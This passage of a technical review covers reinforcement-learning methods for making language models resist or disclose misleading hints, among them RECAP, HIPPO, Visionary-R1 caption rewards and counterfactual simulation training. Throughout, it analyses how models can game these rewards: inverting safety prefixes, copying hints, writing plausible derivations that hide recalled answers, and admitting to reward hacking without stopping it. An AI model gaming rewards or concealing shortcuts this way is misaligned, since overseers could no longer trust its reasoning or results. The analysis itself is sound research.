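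The data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefixes. Peng and colleagues trained two open models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose attempts are all bad or all good. Compared with DAPO without prefixes, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21% on harmful requests disguised as something else, such as role play. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose by 7.8%, and the models kept their mathematical ability.

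The prefixes could also teach the model to do the opposite of what they suggest. Every prefix that leans towards helping comes with a request the model should refuse, and every prefix that leans towards refusing comes with one it should help with. If helping and refusing are treated as the only two options, this matches the case in which every hint is wrong and always doing the opposite earns full reward. The model could therefore succeed on these prompts without judging the request.

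This rule can't work throughout training because the prompts without prefixes contain nothing to invert. Peng and colleagues found that the share of prefixed prompts controls a trade-off between safety and excessive refusal, and that safety was lower when $\alpha$ was 1 than at intermediate values. Perhaps a model that always received a prefix learned to react against it, or had no practice at beginning its own reasoning. Training with good prefixes made the models less safe than training without prefixes. This fits the risk of training only on correct hints, since a model can get the reward by continuing a good opening it didn't write.

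Inversion can't explain all of RECAP's success, because the models also improved on requests without prefixes. They also revised their reasoning more often and stayed safer when an attacker repeatedly replaced it with unsafe text. To measure how much inversion the training introduced, a tester could give the trained model a harmful request along with the start of sound reasoning. If the model had learned to invert instead of judging the request, it would reject that reasoning and help with the request.

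### Signs of reliability

A model can use text selectively only if something distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text, such as the source, its track record, or content that the model can check. Such a signal helps only if it predicts which text is correct in training. In several of these experiments it did not, either by design or because of how the data was constructed.

| Training | Possible sign | Whether it predicts good text in training |
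|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The user is a professor | No, the professor is right half the time |
| Chua and colleagues | The wording of the suggestion | No, the suggested option is random |
| Song and colleagues | Past agreement with the model | No, the record is independent of current behaviour |
| *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* | The document's relevance to the question | Yes |
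| *RAFT* | A passage that answers the question | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the document answers the query | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | Whether the reasoning suits the request | Yes, but every prefix is bad |

How much a track record helps a model depends on how well it predicts accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly on its own. Half its advisers are right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so the model scores 50% if it follows everyone. If a track record identifies the good advisers, and the model follows only them and answers the rest on its own, it scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 80\%$. If the record is unrelated to accuracy, as in KAIROS, following the half with the better record gives $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 60\%$, which is below the 70% it would score by ignoring everyone. A reward for correct answers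 would therefore teach the model to use the record in the first case and ignore it in the second.

The evidence for mixing reliable and unreliable text is strongest when the model can check the content. The model trained on both relevant and irrelevant documents did better with random documents and no worse with top-ranked ones. Persuasion-balanced training also taught the model to accept answers selectively when it could compare how plausible two answers were. By contrast, the two experiments with random user suggestions aimed to make the model ignore the suggestions, and their results are consistent with that.

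The comparison is poorly controlled because the experiments used different models, training methods and kinds of bad text. Irrelevant documents are also easier to reject than false ones. A model can reject an article about football because it doesn't address a question about chemistry, but a false article about chemistry would pass that check. Success with irrelevant documents is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect false ones.

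No experiment here gave the model a track record that predicted who was right. KAIROS could be adapted to do this by making some peers right more often than others in both the earlier rounds and the new question, while keeping the overall share of right answers the same. The test would then swap the peers' histories without changing their current answers. A model that had learned to use the histories, rather than judge only the answers, would change which peer it followed.

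## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Even with mixed hints, a reward based only on the final answer gives a model the same credit for counting the chairs as for guessing the number correctly. Several groups have therefore added a reward for the reasoning.

### Requiring the reasoning to match the answer

Zhao and colleagues repeated their training on spatial, counting and geometry questions with a stricter reward. They used Qwen3 to judge whether the reasoning in each attempt supported the final answer, and rewarded a correct answer only if it did.

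In a run without hints, rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer kept the model's answers consistent with its reasoning. It also generally raised the share of ordinary questions on which the model was both correct and consistent. However, the model relied too heavily on misleading text, probably as a side effect of the reward. A model trained only on answers can continue a false reasoning prefix and still give the right answer, as SpaceR did with the yellow apples. The stricter reward gives no credit for that, so the model learns to give whatever answer its reasoning reaches, and a false hint that enters the reasoning then determines the answer.

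Combining the consistency reward with mixed hints made training unstable, and the model's output often collapsed. Zhao and colleagues published two examples. In the first, a false caption placed celery sticks between the hummus and the chocolates, and the model only repeated that claim as its reasoning before answering "celery sticks". The model trained on mixed hints without the consistency reward had described the carrots and answered correctly. The second question asked whether a person in a yellow hat was on the right, and a false prefix placed the person there. The model added one line concluding that the answer was "right", and answered "right" even though the question required a yes or no.

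### Why the model may have learned to copy

An attempt now earns full reward only if its answer is correct and its reasoning agrees with that answer. When the hint is correct, the model can easily meet both conditions by copying it into the reasoning and the answer. An attempt that describes the photograph independently can fail either condition. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse occurs because attempts with correct hints earn a disproportionate share of the reward, which moves the model towards following hints in general.

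Incorrect hints should discourage copying, since a copied wrong answer earns no reward for the answer. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why this effect might be too weak. In the earlier illustration, a model answered correctly 95% of the time with a correct hint and 40% with a wrong one, so 34% of groups of eight had mixed outcomes with correct hints and 98% with wrong ones. Suppose the reasoning matches only four in five of the correct answers. Under the consistency reward, the success rates fall to 76% with correct hints and 32% with wrong ones, and the shares of mixed groups become 89% and 95%. Correct hints would then supply almost half of the hinted groups that produce an update, up from about a quarter. In those groups, copying the hint always gives the right answer, and many of the failures are attempts that reached the right answer with mismatched reasoning.

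The average reward changes too. If half the hints are correct, a model that copies them all earns the reward 50% of the time. A model that ignores them and answers 70% of questions correctly would normally earn more, but if its reasoning supports only 70% of those correct answers, it earns the reward 49% of the time. It could recover the lost reward by making its reasoning support its correct answers more often, so the outcome may depend on which behavior develops first. Once the model copies the hint in every attempt, all attempts in a hinted group receive the same reward, which makes copying hard to reverse.

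These calculations show the hypothesis is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it. The celery example fits it well, but the answer "right" does not. That answer would probably have earned nothing even if the prefix had been true, and it looks more like a general breakdown of the model's output. Errors by the judge could also have contributed. When people checked the same kind of judge, it tended to call consistent outputs inconsistent, and a single copied sentence gives it few chances to make that mistake. A developer could separate these explanations by logging rewards for each kind of hint, or by applying the consistency check only to questions without hints. If training still collapsed with the check limited this way, the easy reward for copying correct hints could not be the whole cause.

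Zhao and colleagues conclude that the original model could not tell valid hints from invalid ones, particularly in reasoning prefixes. A consistency reward cannot teach it to do so, because the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning matches the photograph. A model can earn the reward by choosing an answer first and then writing one sentence that agrees with it.

### Comparing an attempt with a deliberate shortcut

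In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) use correct hints to produce examples of the reasoning they want to discourage. They are concerned about memorised answers, because datasets for reinforcement learning often reuse problems from a model's earlier training. The model may then recall an answer and invent reasoning for it. A memorised answer works much like a correct hint, but a developer cannot remove it from the prompt.

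The HIPPO method samples two kinds of attempt at each problem. In an ordinary attempt, the model reasons and then answers. In a hinted attempt, the model starts with the correct answer and writes the reasoning after it. A small language model then compares each correct ordinary attempt with eight hinted ones. It looks for sound logic, valid knowledge, depth and clarity, and checks for claims with no visible source. It compares each pair in both orders, because the order often affects such a model's judgement.

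The win rate of an ordinary attempt $z$ is

$$w(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(z, z'_k)$$

where $z'_k$ is a hinted attempt, $K$ is 8, and $J$ runs from 0 if the judge prefers the hinted attempt to 1 if it prefers the ordinary one. The total reward gives weight 1 to a correct answer, 1 to the required format, and 0.25 to a win rate above 0.5. An incorrect answer cannot earn the last part.

The effect of that 0.25 depends on the rest of the group. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, all eight keep to the format, and two of the correct ones beat the hinted attempts. The advantages are about +1.21 for those two, +0.77 for the other two correct attempts and −0.99 for the incorrect ones, so training still reinforces a correct attempt suspected of taking a shortcut. If all eight are correct and four win their comparisons, the advantages are +1 for the winners and −1 for the rest. The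 reward therefore discourages shortcuts most strongly when every attempt is correct, which is when the model is most likely to have memorised the answer.

Lin and colleagues derive the reward from the aim of keeping the model's ordinary attempts distinguishable from shortcut ones. They could have maximised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two directly, but it has no upper limit and becomes noisier as the reasoning gets longer. The win rate gives a bounded substitute. If $\bar w$ is its average, then

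$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge 2\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \ge 2\left(\bar w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of attempt give to any set of texts. An average win rate of 90% guarantees a divergence of at least 0.32. But the guarantee covers any difference the judge can detect, including a difference in style. It does not establish that the ordinary attempts reached their answers by reasoning.

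To test the method, the researchers chose about 5,000 problems each in mathematics and medicine, leaving out those the model already solved more than half the time. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mostly on answers without reasoning, to imitate memorisation, then used reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy across several test sets, with some general reasoning included in the mathematics column.

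| Training | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning, answer reward | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Also scoring each attempt's reasoning separately | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Also comparing ordinary attempts with one another | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Also comparing them with a reference solution in view | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

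The other three reasoning rewards did worse than rewarding the answer alone in both subjects, so a reward for reasoning is evidently easy to get wrong. HIPPO beat the answer reward by 1.5 points in mathematics and 2.4 in medicine, but most of the medical gain comes from two narrow subsets of GPQA, on genetics and molecular biology. On MedQA, the source of the medical training problems, HIPPO scored 61.7% and the answer reward 61.2%.

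The threshold also matters. When the researchers used the raw win rate as the reward instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, accuracy on MedQA fell to 58.3%, below the result for the answer reward. Halving the weight of the rounded reward gave 62.0%. Lin and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no score gives the tightest bound in their derivation. Rounding may also remove some of the noise from the judge.

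The hinted attempts make the judge's task easier. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label reasoning as good or bad, then tested smaller judges against those labels. When Qwen2.5-7B assessed attempts one by one, it was right 54% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When it compared them with hinted attempts, it scored a good attempt above a bad one 73% of the time. Qwen3-4B reached 78% on the same measure, so it still made many errors.

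A published example suggests that such judges can miss factual errors in reasoning that reads well. The question describes a child with whooping cough and asks how to culture the bacterium. The model trained with the answer reward named the wrong bacterium but chose the right medium. HIPPO's model chose the same medium and reasoned better, identifying the bacterium correctly. The researchers call its reasoning faithful, but it also equated pertussis toxin with pertactin, which is a different protein.

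A model could exploit the reward in the same way, by recalling an answer and learning to write a careful derivation that hides the recall, because the judge sees only the text. Lin and colleagues also did not test whether HIPPO's models resist hints in a prompt. They used only correct answers as hints, and suggest trying incorrect ones in future work because these could produce a wider range of reasoning errors for the judge to compare.

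### Captions that must contain enough to answer

For image questions, a reward can instead test whether the model extracted useful information from the picture. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, found that GRPO taught a small vision-language model to write short, uninformative reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. They required the model to write a detailed caption of its own before reasoning and answering. The language part of the model then received only the caption and the question. If it could answer correctly without the image, the caption earned a reward:

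$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{caption}}$$

Each of the three rewards on the right is 0 or 1. To measure how much each part contributes, the researchers trained on charts for the first two sets of test questions below and on everyday scenes for the other two.

| Test questions | No training | GRPO | GRPO with captions | GRPO with captions and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
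| MathVista | 61.5% | 59.0% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| MathVision | 19.1% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| MMStar | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| MMBench | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 87.6% |

Writing a caption produced more than half of the gain over GRPO on every set, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5 points. In one example, the model had to count the shipments with exactly 56 boxes. Without the caption reward, its caption described the type of chart but left out the data. With the reward, it listed all eleven values, none of which was 56, and correctly answered zero.

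The results depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a constant penalty of the usual strength, the model eventually produced long, meaningless text. With a weaker constant penalty, it moved its reasoning into the caption and left the reasoning section empty. Accuracy on MathVista was about 61% in both cases, so most of the method's advantage disappeared. Xia and colleagues avoided both failures by starting with a strong penalty and reducing it gradually. They also told the model that read the captions to reply "Hacking Sample" if a caption contained reasoning, explanations or answers.

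That filter cannot catch every shortcut, because a description sometimes gives the answer. "The image shows two chairs" is purely descriptive, but it also answers a question about how many chairs there are. A model could decide on a number first and then put it in the caption. Some questions can also be guessed without a useful caption, and the model is then rewarded for a caption that contributed nothing.

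Xia and colleagues trained without hints, so their results don't show how the caption reward would work with them. Copying a false hint of five chairs into the caption would lead to a wrong answer and earn nothing, but copying the correct hint of two would earn the same caption reward as looking at the photograph. The caption reward would therefore have the same weakness that Zhao and colleagues suspect in the consistency reward. A developer could remove it by revealing the hint after the model writes its caption and before it starts reasoning.

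### Admitting that a hint mattered

Other researchers train models to disclose a hint's influence, whether or not they resist it. Disclosure and resistance are separate abilities. If a caption says there are five chairs when there are only two, a model that answers "five, because the caption says so" discloses the influence but is still wrong, while a model can also count two chairs correctly without mentioning the caption. Bias-augmented consistency training aims at resistance by teaching a model to respond as if it had received no suggestion.

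In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train a model to acknowledge when hints that point to wrong answers influence it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model on reasoning that originally concealed this influence and that a language model has rewritten to mention the hint. They then apply reinforcement learning to tasks in which new kinds of hint indicate which wrong answers will earn a high reward. Following these hints earns the most reward, so the test measures whether the model discloses that it is doing so.

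*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), an article from the company Scale AI, reports that the method raised transparency from 11% to 94%. This figure measures how openly the model reports its shortcuts, not how often it takes them. Siegel describes the approach as getting the model to admit to reward hacking instead of stopping it.

The simplest way for a model to game this training is to report every time that the hint affected its answer. Examples that only add missing reports do nothing to discourage false ones. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) addresses this by penalising both false and missing reports.

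The model answers a question once with a hint and once without it. Another language model, the simulator, reads the hinted question and the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer without the hint. If the hint changed the answer, the reasoning must make that clear for the simulator to predict correctly. Reasoning that claims the hint changed the answer when it didn't would mislead the simulator.

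When the simulator's prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten tries to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. Hase and Potts found that rewriting was five times as efficient as relying on reinforcement learning to discover good reasoning. They also train on many of the model's answers to questions without hints, to keep those answers stable.

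Their measure of success combines two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. The hints reserved for testing changed 16% of the model gpt-oss-120b's answers to a set of general knowledge questions. A simulator that never flagged an answer would be right 84% of the time, but its G-mean would be zero. The G-mean would also be zero if the model always reported that a hint had influenced it and the simulator therefore flagged every answer.

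The training raised detection of hint influence by about 35 points. In a direct comparison by Hase and Potts, their method raised the G-mean by 27 points and Turpin and colleagues' method by 5. When the two questions differed in more general ways, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argue against an option, so the model may have learned to report a familiar kind of influence more than to explain its answers in general.

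Hase and Potts state that a trained model may still defer to the professor as much as before. A developer could use the model's admissions to find suspect answers and ask those questions again without the hint. This would correct some answers that the model got wrong because of wrong hints, but it would also undo the corrections that came from right hints, since an admission does not indicate whether the hint was right.

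A model could also make accurate admissions without self-knowledge. It could learn that professors' opinions usually change its answers on hard questions, and mention the opinion whenever a hard question includes one. The simulator would often predict correctly, even though the model had no access to what caused a particular answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this possibility in a related task. They trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, using thousands of edits to ordinary prompts instead of planted hints. The models also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers, which is broader transfer than earlier training on hints had achieved. But when they trained one model on data about another, it predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. They found no evidence that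 the models had privileged access to their own workings.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. The larger of two models improved from 59% to 68% at attributing its answers to hints, while the smaller did not improve. On other behaviours, the explanations produced after training helped weak language models predict what the model would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.
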